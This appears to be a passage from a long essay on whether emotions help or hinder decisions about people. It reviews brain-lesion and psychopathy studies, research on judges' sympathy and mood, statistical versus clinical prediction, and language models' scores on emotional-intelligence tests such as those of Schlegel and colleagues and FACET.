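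Everyone read 50 short scenarios and answered a yes-or-no question about each, in the form "Would you … in order to …?" Eighteen scenarios raised no moral issue. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. In the moral dilemmas, yes was usually the utilitarian answer, the one with the best total result for everybody.

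The groups differed reliably only on the 13 personal dilemmas that divided the comparison groups, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a number of people. On these, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy people and 5.4 times those of the people with other brain damage. If a healthy person said yes to a dilemma 25% of the time, for example, a patient would say yes about 60% of the time. The groups did not differ reliably on the non-moral scenarios, the impersonal dilemmas, or eight easy personal dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every patient said no to all eight easy dilemmas.

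Koenigs and colleagues propose that the patients fell back on explicit rules, one against harming people and another in favour of saving as many as possible. When only one rule applies, or both support the same answer, someone following them answers as everyone else does. When the rules conflict, most people decide by their aversion to the harm, which the patients had little of. If this is right, an official with the same damage would handle routine late reports normally but would differ from her colleagues when a rule and a hardship favour different decisions.

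The study shows that the patients judged differently from healthy people, but not that they judged worse. A committed utilitarian would say they judged better. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) gives stronger evidence of impairment. It reports that patients of this kind judge mainly by outcomes and neglect what the person meant to do, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to cause harm. Few moral theories would recommend judging this way. Someone who judged late reports like this would see no difference between a claimant who was late because she was burying her brother and one who had not bothered to report on time.

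It is less clear that lost feeling is the cause. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, apparently out of anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that this rules out a simple explanation based on altered emotional responses, and notes that the game used real money while the dilemmas were imaginary. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage blunts concern for others but leaves patients short-tempered when provoked. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues had found that damage in this region also impairs cognitive empathy, so the patients may have understood other people less well, besides feeling less for them.

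Other evidence does connect arousal with the refusal to do harm. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, and their skin conductance showed more emotional arousal. Still, Hu and Jiang (2014) wrote in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* that researchers had not yet specified what this prefrontal region contributes.

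Koenigs's patients, like Shamay-Tsoory's, had grown up with normal feelings. Damage in childhood seems to be worse. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that injuries to this part of the brain before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists correction. This suggests that people need feelings more for learning what matters to others than for applying what they have learned.

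### Psychopathy

Some critics compare artificial intelligence to psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, little guilt or empathy, manipulation, and impulsive, antisocial conduct. Since its signs usually appear early in life, people with the disorder have probably never had much affective empathy to learn from. If moral knowledge requires such empathy, they should lack that knowledge.

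In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested this in a Dutch forensic hospital. They gave 21 of the dilemmas that Koenigs's patients had answered to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic group. On the dilemmas, all three groups were more willing to cause impersonal harm than personal harm, and their answers did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that judging moral dilemmas does not require normal emotional processing.

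Fourteen people are too few to support so strong a conclusion. In four of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the psychopathic group was 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to cause it. That could be chance or a real difference that a larger study would confirm. The wording is also a problem, because participants said whether they would do the act, not whether it was wrong. The distinction seems to matter, since *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) found the contrast its title describes. It also lists earlier studies, some of which found that psychopathy had no effect on answers to dilemmas, while others found a tilt towards utilitarian answers.

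An older test asks people to separate moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Early studies found that psychopathic offenders treated both as equally forbidden. But prisoners may exaggerate how wrong everything is to look reformed. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed that incentive by telling 109 offenders that half the acts on the list belonged in each category. An offender's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted them. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

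The philosopher Neil Levy objects in *Psychopaths and blame* that telling people how many acts are moral wrongs helps them considerably. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the differences in the offenders' answers, and Levy thinks a clever person can do well by picking up patterns in how others use moral words. He also notes that offenders with higher scores for emotional deficits in particular did worse. He thinks they relied on other people's usage where they could, and had trouble when they had to judge for themselves.

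The dilemmas may also test the wrong thing. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they were designed to examine abstract principles, and found that psychopathic traits in ordinary volunteers did affect judgements about causing distress. Judging distress is much closer to a benefit official's work than deciding what to do about a runaway boxcar. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some people what they found acceptable and others what society would accept. The study linked psychopathic traits both to different personal standards and to a weaker grasp of what society accepts. Knowing without caring is therefore probably only a partial explanation of how these traits affect moral judgement.

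### Do emotions reveal what matters?

Several philosophers have argued that emotions are one of the ways people find out what has value, in addition to helping them learn and apply moral rules.

Ronald de Sousa, in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), drew on the frame problem from artificial intelligence. Any situation involves endless facts and consequences, so a reasoner who checked each one for relevance would never act. De Sousa proposed that emotions limit the search by making some things stand out and some questions seem worth asking. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Martha Nussbaum went further and argued that emotions are themselves judgements of value. On her account, to grieve is to accept fully that someone of great importance in one's life is gone, and a person who can state that fact but remains unmoved has not taken in what it means.

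Christine Tappolet defends the comparison with the senses most directly, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016). Sight presents a tomato as red, and fear presents a dog as dangerous. This explains why someone can still fear a spider that she knows is harmless, just as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer after she has measured both. Emotions sometimes mislead people, but so do eyes, and people rightly trust their eyes until they have a reason to doubt them. On this view, an official in the benefit office who feels compassion when reading the claimant's letter perceives how serious the loss is, and a colleague who reads it and feels nothing misses this.

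Michael Brady, in *Emotional Insight* (2013), answers that emotions and perceptions justify beliefs differently. "I can see it" is enough to explain how I know a tomato is red, but to explain how I know a dog is dangerous, I have to go beyond "I'm afraid of it" and mention the bared teeth or the growling. Those facts would justify the belief just as well for someone who was not afraid. Brady concludes that emotions serve to seize attention and hold it while the person looks for reasons. The official's compassion makes her read the letter twice, but the facts that justify the waiver are that the brother died, the mother needed care and the claimant depends on the money. A colleague who felt no compassion could list the same facts and reach the same decision.

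Defenders of the perceptual view can reply that the list does not include how much weight each item should get. Someone must still decide how much a brother's death counts against a deadline, and a person who has never cared about anybody may have no way to tell. He could learn the usual weights from other people, much as a colour-blind driver learns that the top light means stop. But he may need help with unusual cases, as the driver would if the lights were in a different order.

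The evidence from Koenigs's patients partly supports both views. Their feelings were badly impaired, yet they refused every plainly wrong act, so a person can retain knowledge of value without much feeling at the time, as we would expect on Brady's view. But they judged differently from other people in cases that the rules didn't settle, which is where, on the perceptual view, feeling guides judgment.

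### From people to machines

The evidence supports a modest form of premise 2, that understanding people requires emotional capacities, for human beings. Feelings normally help people learn what matters to others. People with impaired emotions can usually still recognize obvious wrongs, but they are more likely to judge hard cases differently from other people, overlook intentions, or fail to act on what they know is right. The evidence is weaker for the claim that every sound decision requires a feeling at the moment of deciding.

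This evidence does not transfer directly to a computer, because brain injuries show only what human brains rely on. In Damasio's theory, a marker gives an option a value based on past results, and that can happen without a body. In the gambling task, a simple program could draw ten cards from each deck, record a net loss of $250 on two decks and a net gain of $250 on the other two, and draw the remaining 60 cards from the winning decks, C and D. At the usual rates, it would finish $1,500 ahead. Maia and McClelland note that in many models, people learn unconsciously through adjustments to the connections in a neural network, without any bodily signal.

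The same caution applies to evidence that seems to favour machines. Some psychopathic offenders sort moral wrongs correctly, but this does not show that a program would, because the offenders have human needs and have spent their lives among other people.

The gambling task also makes things easy for a program by stating every result in dollars. The claimant's letter gives no such figure. People have to supply the weight of a bereavement, either by writing rules or through decisions and descriptions of grief that the program learns from. Somewhat like the colour-blind driver, the program relies on other people's knowledge, which may serve it well in familiar cases. Whether it fails in unfamiliar cases depends on how its makers built and trained it, so studies of injured or psychopathic people can't settle that question.

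## Do feelings make real decisions about people better or worse?

Researchers have used experiments and court records to study how ordinary feelings affect the decisions of officials and judges. The findings depend a good deal on where a feeling comes from.

Psychologists call an emotion integral if the case itself causes it, as when the benefit official reads about the funeral and feels pity. An emotion is incidental if it comes from elsewhere, such as a bad temper after a quarrel at home. Pity for the claimant may at least respond to something that should count, whereas nobody thinks the quarrel should cost her money. But people can't reliably tell which kind they are feeling. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) quotes a review reporting that people angered by one situation want to blame others who had no part in it, without realizing that the anger has carried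 over.

### A child on a waiting list

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether empathy leads people to help others for the others' own sake, and found strong support for the idea. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he describes this empathy as an emotion directed at someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson and colleagues asked whether the same feeling can make people unfair.

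In one of their two experiments, participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a terminal illness. Sheri was waiting for help from a charity that could make the rest of her life more comfortable. The researchers told half the participants to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how Sheri felt. All participants could then move her into a group that would get help at once. They knew that other children ranked above her because those children had applied earlier, needed the help more or had less time to live, and that moving her would make those children wait longer.

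Of the participants who imagined her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who listened objectively. Both groups heard the same recording, so the difference came from how they listened, not from knowing more about her.

Empathy did not seem to change people's idea of what was fair. In the other experiment, participants who favoured someone they felt for agreed with everybody else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Batson and his colleagues concluded that empathy and justice are separate motives, and that people sometimes act on empathy when the two conflict.

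The same thing could easily happen in a benefit office. Suppose the office can afford ten waivers a month, and the official has spoken to a bereaved claimant but has not opened the other files. If she pictures the claimant's last few weeks, she will be more inclined to approve the waiver, and someone with a stronger case may lose out. But like the participants, she knows only one of the people affected. The experiment does not show what she would do if she imagined each of them in turn.

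### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom used this experiment in *Against Empathy* (2016), a wider criticism of affective empathy. He compares affective empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel it more readily for those who are attractive or who resemble them. It also doesn't increase in proportion to the number of people affected, so one named child can move people more than a thousand unnamed ones. It can encourage cruelty when feeling for a victim turns into a wish to hurt whoever is to blame. Bloom considers cognitive empathy useful, but just as useful to a bully as to a nurse. He recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare and then reasoning about how best to improve it.

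Batson's experiment is awkward evidence for this view because he defines the feeling he studied to include compassion, which Bloom wants to keep. If the experiment counts against sharing Sheri's distress, it also counts against feeling compassion for her. The problem may be attending to one person at a time, whatever the feeling.

Other critics doubt that empathy's reach is fixed. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found in 2011 that people felt less for eight suffering children than for one mainly when they expected to be asked for money. They seemed to be suppressing their feelings to avoid the cost, which suggests that people have some control over how far their empathy extends. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) reject the choice between reasoning and empathy in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*.

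Bloom's position also supports machine decisions less than it may appear to. He wants officials who reason carefully about people they care about, so a system that reasons carefully but cares about nobody meets only part of his recommendation. Still, he is right about the danger in cases like Sheri's, where one person is vivid and the people who would lose out if she were helped are not.

### Likeable litigants

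Federal judges in the United States swear to administer justice "without respect to persons", so their feelings about a litigant should not affect their rulings. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) tested whether judges can set such feelings aside, using six experiments with about 1,800 American and Canadian judges. Each judge read a short invented case and ruled on it. The legal question stayed the same, but some judges read about a sympathetic litigant and others about an unsympathetic one.

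In the first case, a Peruvian man had pasted a forged American visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification card. Half the judges were told he was a father who wanted to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant, and the other half were told a drug cartel had sent him to track down a thief. His motive had no bearing on the definition of forgery, yet 44% of judges ruled against the father and 60% ruled against the man sent by the cartel.

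The table gives the share of judges who ruled in the litigant's favour in this case and four others.

| Legal question | Litigants compared | For the more sympathetic | For the less sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a forged visa in a real passport a forged identity card? | Father; cartel's man | 56% | 40% |
| Does a doctor's statement obtained after arrest excuse marijuana possession? | Dying accountant; unemployed 19-year-old on probation | 84% | 54% |
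| May a jail strip-search everyone it admits? | Student protester; armed robber | 84% | 50% |
| Should the court cancel a credit card debt? | Debtor who visited a sick mother; debtor on a spring-break holiday | 52% | 32% |
| Was a drug test of a ferry-terminal janitor lawful? | Marijuana user; heroin user | 56% | 45% |

In the sixth experiment, judges tended to award higher damages against a polluter from another state than against a local one. Chance could more easily explain the difference in the janitor's case than the other differences. The result went the other way in a further trial run, where appellate judges were less favourable to a nun than to a robber, though chance could easily have produced that gap.

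Most of the judges would probably have ruled the same way for either man, because the forgery result shifted by only 16 percentage points even though the two men were very different. Wistrich and colleagues had also chosen questions on which the law was unclear. They concluded that sympathy affects how judges use their discretion, and did not claim that judges ignore clear rules. Sympathy for a defendant also swayed federal judges in a mock war-crimes appeal, which researchers have since given to language models.

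Specialist experience did not reliably protect judges from the influence of their feelings. Canadian judges who specialized in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically, but New York's criminal judges showed a gap of 43 points.

Changing the strip-search case worked better. When the student sued only for herself, she did 34 points better than the robber. When each plaintiff sued on behalf of everyone the jail had searched, the gap fell to 14 points. The evidence for this reduction is weaker than for the main effect, but the reduction fits Bloom's image of the spotlight. A reminder of the people outside the courtroom may have been enough to widen the spotlight.

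Whether sympathy did any harm depends on the task. Formalists, who think judges should apply the stated rule without regard to sympathy or wider fairness, would condemn all the differences in the table. The English judge Patrick Devlin, whom Wistrich and colleagues quote, thought a judge who could ignore the merits when two results were almost equally defensible would be inhumane. But a ruling on what counts as forgery also affects the next defendant, whatever his motive. In sentencing, the law lets judges consider a defendant's background and motives, and the judges who also chose a sentence gave the father less time than the cartel's man. They could have expressed all their sympathy in the sentence without letting it affect how they defined forgery.

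Terry Maroney, a law professor who studies judges' emotions, doubts that the experiments measured emotion in general. Maroney (2015) argues in *Why Choose?* that a one-page sketch prompts a quick feeling of liking or disliking, which then stands in for an answer to the harder legal question. That feeling is a small part of emotional life, and it may have little in common with the concern a judge develops for a family over a long custody hearing, or with anger that she has noticed and brought under control. Maroney also thinks that expecting judges to have no feelings makes their work harder, because it encourages them to suppress emotions instead of managing them well.

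### Football results and lunch breaks

Eren and Mocan looked for the effects of an emotion that, unlike sympathy for a litigant, had nothing to do with the case. They compared the results of Louisiana State University's (LSU) football team, which has an enormous following, with the sentences that juvenile court judges gave first-time offenders aged 10 to 17 between 1996 and 2012. They used bookmakers' forecasts to identify upset losses, which were games LSU lost when it was favored by at least four points.

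In the week after an upset loss by LSU, judges set terms about 32 days longer than usual, a 6% increase on the average of 514 days. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 58 days. Several checks support the result. The effect was stronger among judges who had studied at LSU. Other prominent teams' upsets made no difference, and neither did games that LSU had yet to play. Upset losses did not affect whether judges chose custody or probation.

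The extra time fell mainly on Black defendants, whose terms rose by about 43 days, compared with 5 for white defendants. The evidence for this racial gap is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. If the gap is real, a bad weekend brought out a hidden bias, since Eren and Mocan found no racial difference in the length of terms in ordinary weeks. They did not measure the judges' moods, but it is hard to think of a legal reason for the pattern.

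A better-known study of judges' working conditions has much weaker evidence behind it. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the judge had stopped to eat. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges tire as they make decisions and fall back on refusing, which is easier. A break might help by providing food, rest or a better mood, but the records could not show which.

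This explanation works only if the cases before a break resemble the cases after it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, found that they differ. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the effect still appeared in new analyses.

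A second objection is that favourable rulings took longer than refusals, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch. If the next case looks like a quick refusal, he hears it, but if it looks like a longer one that may succeed, he stops early and hears it afterwards. Refusals then become more common just before lunch and successes just after it, even if he decides every case on its merits. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated judges who planned ahead like this and concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect. Collins, in *The “effect is too large” heuristic*, notes that the simulation produced a drop similar in size to the one in the real data.

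The size of the drop is suspicious. A fall from 65% to 5% means that the odds of success at the start of a session are about 35 times the odds at the end. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argues that no psychological mechanism could have so large an effect and that psychologists should stop citing the finding. Mind Hacks' *Rational judges, not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016) is more cautious and treats the simulation as a reason for doubt but not as conclusive. Meier, Levav and Meier (2020), in *Early Release and Recidivism*, later found that Israeli judges did refuse more requests the longer it had been since a break, but the pattern was weaker than in the original study, which Levav had also worked on. A small effect of tiredness is therefore plausible. Supporters of algorithms in court often cite the hungry judge to show that human judges are unreliable, but the football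 study would support their case better.

### Impressions and formulas

If feelings sometimes mislead people, a method that leaves them out might do better. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, examined this possibility in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the facts and forms an overall impression, while in mechanical prediction a fixed formula combines the facts, for instance by adding points for each previous conviction and subtracting points for a steady job. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods in predicting outcomes such as success in training and parole violations. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

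William Grove and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a 2000 analysis of 136 studies. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Experience did not help the experts much. They did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, where personal impressions are strongest. This does not prove feelings were to blame, because interviews also provide many irrelevant details that could distract an unemotional person.

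The gap is larger in hiring. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) combined a small number of studies in which experts and formulas used the same information about candidates. The formulas' forecasts correlated at .44 with later job performance and the experts' at .28, so the formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance and the experts for about 8%. In many such comparisons, people still supplied some of the information, such as an interviewer's rating of how well a candidate listens, and the formula replaced only the final step of weighing it all.

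Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but someone knows that he has just broken his leg. A death in the claimant's family could justify overruling the formula too, if no earlier case resembled hers. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to do so too often.

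Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail hearings in New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a program on past cases to estimate this risk. They calculated that releasing the people with the lowest estimated risk could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates.

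These figures rely partly on outcomes that nobody observed. When a judge jails a defendant, no one finds out whether he would have returned to court. He may also differ from released defendants with similar records in some way that the judge noticed but the file doesn't mention, such as having family in the courtroom.

To reduce this problem, Kleinberg and his colleagues compared lenient and strict judges who had similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can have the program jail the 10 it rates riskiest and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. In these tests, the program's choices led to fewer missed court dates. But the method can only check decisions to jail more people. To estimate what would happen if the program released people whom the judges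 had jailed, the researchers had to assume that those people would behave roughly like released defendants with similar files.

Kleinberg and his colleagues also trained a program to predict the judges' own decisions, and it made better choices than the judges did. Such a program copies a judge's general approach but leaves out whatever varies from one hearing to the next. They suggested that this might include the judge's mood and the defendant's appearance, though they could not observe either.

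All these comparisons concern forecasts that someone can eventually check, such as whether a defendant returns to court. No later event will show whether the bereaved claimant deserved her waiver. Whether she reports on time next month would not settle it, because an official might reasonably forgive her even if she seemed likely to be late again.

An office could build a formula from officials' past waivers instead, but those past decisions would then become the standard. Most incidental feelings, such as anger after a quarrel at home, would average out because they are unrelated to what is in the files. Integral feelings would carry over into the formula because they respond to facts in the files. A formula trained on the forgery rulings, for example, would treat fathers more leniently. The football study suggests that the two kinds of feeling can also mix. If upset losses lengthen mainly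 Black teenagers' terms, a formula trained on those terms could still give Black teenagers some of the extra days, even if it ignored football results.

### Equity and mercy

In "Equity and Mercy" (1993), Martha Nussbaum defends an old tradition of thought about when to depart from a rule. Aristotle observed that lawmakers have to write in general terms, so their rules will sometimes go wrong in cases they did not foresee. Equity corrects the rule to match what they would have said about the case at hand. Aristotle compared equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

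The Roman philosopher Seneca similarly argued that a merciful judge can find that someone did wrong and still choose a lighter penalty after learning how the person came to do it. Nussbaum compares this judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a character's life from the character's point of view without excusing everything the character does.

Mercy in Nussbaum's sense takes more work than the quick sympathy in the experiments. The judges in the marijuana case learned in a few lines that one defendant was dying and that the other had beaten his former girlfriend. Nussbaum's judge would want to know the second defendant's history too. Such mercy requires attention to unappealing people, who tend not to get quick sympathy.

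The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy saw a dilemma in the idea of a merciful judge. A lighter penalty given for a good reason is simply justice, and one given without a good reason is unfair to everyone who received the full penalty. In the benefit case, a defender of equity can accept the first half of the dilemma and say that the waiver is just, because treating the claimant like someone who forgot to report would ignore a real difference between them. In practice, though, the result may depend on which official opens the letter and how well the claimant writes. Clearer guidance and a right of appeal would reduce this problem, but guidance that settled every case would be another general rule, with the same weakness that Aristotle described.

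Feelings can also improve the rules. William Brennan, a justice of the US Supreme Court, credited his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) to empathy for people whom officials might wrongly cut off from welfare, as Wistrich and colleagues recount. The decision gave recipients the right to a hearing before an office stopped their payments. It protected everyone in the same position, including people Brennan might have disliked, whereas the participants who moved Sheri up the list put one appealing person ahead of others.

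Seneca praised mercy but considered pity a weakness, and he believed that a wise judge could be merciful with a calm mind. If he was right, the official needs to understand what the claimant went through and be willing to let it affect the decision, but does not need to feel sorry for her. Nussbaum's comparison with reading a novel leaves more room for emotion.

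## How well do machines do on tests of emotional intelligence?

An official has to work out what a claimant went through, whether or not she has to feel sorry for the claimant. Researchers have checked whether language models can do this by giving them tests that psychologists wrote for people. In one widely reported study, the models easily beat the human average.

### Six models and five tests

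In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took five tests ten times, with a new conversation for every attempt. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people. The table also gives the score that random guessing would produce.

| Test | Task | Guessing | People | Models |
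|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Name the emotion someone most likely feels, or its cause | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone who is upset | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts to have when upset at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Choose a response to another person's emotion at work | 20% | 45% | 75% |

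All six models beat the human average on every test. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 did best, with 84% overall, and Gemini 1.5 Flash came last with 76%. Scores usually changed by only a few points from one attempt to the next. Schlegel and colleagues see this as an advantage over people, whose performance varies with mood and tiredness. But the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong, so using one to check another would miss many mistakes.

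The question about the ungrateful boss, from the GECo Regulation test, shows how the scoring works. It asks which two of these thoughts you would have when you are irritated because your boss has complained about neglected work after a big success:

- (a) You should have been better organized and worked on all the projects at once.
- (b) You have to accept that bosses are never fully satisfied.
- (c) The client gave you very positive feedback.
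- (d) Your boss is always unfair to you, and you should consider quitting if this goes on.

The test counts acceptance and thinking about something positive as helpful, and blaming yourself or others as unhelpful, so it treats (b) and (c) as the helpful thoughts. Choosing both earns one point, choosing only one of them earns half a point, and choosing neither earns nothing. Of the six possible pairs, one earns a full point, four earn half and one earns zero, so a person who chose at random would average 50%. The human average is only slightly higher, at 56%.

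People may know more about coping with irritation than their answers suggest, because the question asks what they *would* think, and someone who answers honestly may admit that she would blame herself or her boss. The GECo Management test likewise asks what people would most likely do. A model has no working life to report on, and Schlegel and colleagues describe its task as choosing the correct option. These two tests may therefore compare what people say they would do with what a model has learned is best. They also produced the largest gaps between models and people, at 30 points each, compared with 18 points on the two tests of understanding.

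### How good were the people?

The University of Geneva's press release, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, gives the mistaken impression that the researchers tested people alongside the models. They took the human scores from the studies that first introduced the tests. Those studies mostly used university students, though one recruited workers from an online platform.

In the second part of their project, Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests, two of them shortened, to 467 adults in Britain and the United States. These adults averaged 62%, which would cut the models' lead from 25 points to about 19. On the short form of the STEM they scored 69%, while the Australian students who took the full version scored 52%. The models probably still have a real lead over the average person, but its size depends on which group they are compared with. None of these groups consisted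 of experienced officials or counsellors, who would be a more useful comparison for a benefit office.

The tests also come from Australia and Switzerland, and the models were trained mostly on Western text. Schlegel and colleagues warn that the right answer in one culture may be wrong in another. An official whose claimants mourn in different ways could not assume that an 81% score would hold for all of them.

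### Had the models seen the questions before?

A model may score well because its training text contained the test. Natalie Shapira, an AI researcher, raised this possibility in IEEE Spectrum about related tests of whether models can work out what people believe and intend. The same concern applies to the STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends, because anyone can download their full questions.

The scores do not fit the memory explanation very well. The GECo Regulation questions are under copyright, and Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of most of them. If the models had relied on memory, they should have done worse on that test, but their average score was highest there. This is only indirect evidence, because the questions could have been in the training text despite the copyright.

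Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions. They gave it the correct answers to any questions it had missed, then asked for a new version of each test, including the answers. A separate group of 434 people compared the new scenarios with the old ones and found no close match for 88% of the new ones. When 467 adults took both versions, their average scores were almost the same, at 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. People who did well on one version tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of .46.

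The averages hide large differences between tests. People scored 93% on the new STEM, which made it much too easy, but only 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends. On several GEMOK-Blends questions, very few people chose the answer that ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. Those questions may be hard, or the marked answers may be wrong. The press release says the new tests are as reliable, clear and realistic as the originals, but the two versions met the researchers' own standard for equivalence only on difficulty. Even so, most of the new questions were usable, and a program that had only memorized old ones could not have written them.

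Even a model with extensive knowledge of emotions can apply it unreliably. Schlegel and colleagues cite Ullman (2023), who found that trivial changes to questions about people's beliefs could make models fail. They also point out that real situations are often ambiguous or incomplete, whereas a test question supplies everything needed to answer it.

### Hidden feelings

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, the Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test (FACET). It has 480 items, each in English and Chinese. Language models drafted many of them, and psychologists and psychotherapists rewrote and selected them. The study tested nine models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had drafted some of the items.

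For 300 of the items, FACET reports accuracy, the percentage of answers that match the experts' answer. Questions about what someone feels offer 62 labels, including grievance, resentment, annoyance and dissatisfaction, and only an exact match counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy, at 57% in English and 64% in Chinese.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 81% in the earlier study, so they don't show that the newer models are worse. FACET's questions are different and offer many more possible answers. No people took FACET, so we don't know whether 57% is below or above what an ordinary person would score.

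Comparisons within FACET are safer. One set of questions covers feelings that speakers express openly, and another covers feelings they conceal. In a question about concealed feelings, Mary finds that her husband deletes his messages with an ex-girlfriend. He says he was only clearing his phone's memory. She replies that he and his ex are chatting so happily that perhaps she should leave them to it. Her words are polite, but the experts' answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

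Every model did worse on hidden feelings than on open ones. In English, GPT-5 fell from 60% on open feelings to 32% on hidden ones, where no model scored above 38.33%. Both sets use the same 62 labels, so the long list of near-synonyms cannot by itself explain the drop. The models often mistook controlled resistance for hurt. When a junior employee answered vague criticism by asking whether his senior colleague had any specific suggestions, most models chose "grievance", while the experts chose "aversion" or "dissatisfaction".

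The models did better on hidden feelings in Chinese than in English, with GPT-5 scoring 58% in Chinese. Lv and colleagues translated items back into the original language to check that the two versions matched in meaning. But they also chose the labels to suit the way Chinese speakers express emotion, and sarcasm and face-saving politeness are hard to translate. Some of the drop in English may therefore come from the test itself. People might find the hidden feelings harder too, but we would need human scores to know by how much.

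This weakness would matter in a benefit office, where someone might write only about "sorting out Dad's flat" and the reader would have to infer the death, the grief and the reason for the delay.

Some of FACET's answers are also open to argument. In one question, you are the best man at a wedding and have seen the groom behave promiscuously at his bachelor party. You do not know what he and the bride have agreed about such things. The day before the ceremony, she asks whether you noticed anything unusual. The experts' answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if her doubts persist. Another option is to suggest that she talk to the groom. Many sensible people would choose that option, which FACET scores as wrong.

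### Grading a crisis

FACET also has models rate a person's suicide risk on a five-level scale. Level 1 means passive thoughts of suicide, and level 5 means the person has made an attempt or is preparing one. One case describes a 15-year-old boy who cries at night, has asked in a note whether anyone would care if he disappeared, and has a small knife. He is also keeping up his schoolwork and has invited classmates to a basketball game. The experts put him at level 2, which means active thoughts of suicide without a definite plan.

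Models differed more on this task than on FACET's other tests of reasoning about emotions. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts in 72% of cases, GPT-5 in 64%, and Qwen3 235B in 42%. In Chinese, GLM-4.5 scored only 34%, compared with 20% for guessing. Models had the most trouble telling the middle levels apart. They also tended to overrate the risk when the signals were mixed. For example, several assigned a raised risk to someone who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday.

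All these errors lower an accuracy score by the same amount, even though rating a level 5 case as level 1 could lead to a death, while rating a level 2 case as level 3 might lead only to an unnecessary phone call. To decide whether a model is safe for this work, a crisis service would need to know which mistakes the model makes as well as how many.

### Recognizing a feeling and responding to it

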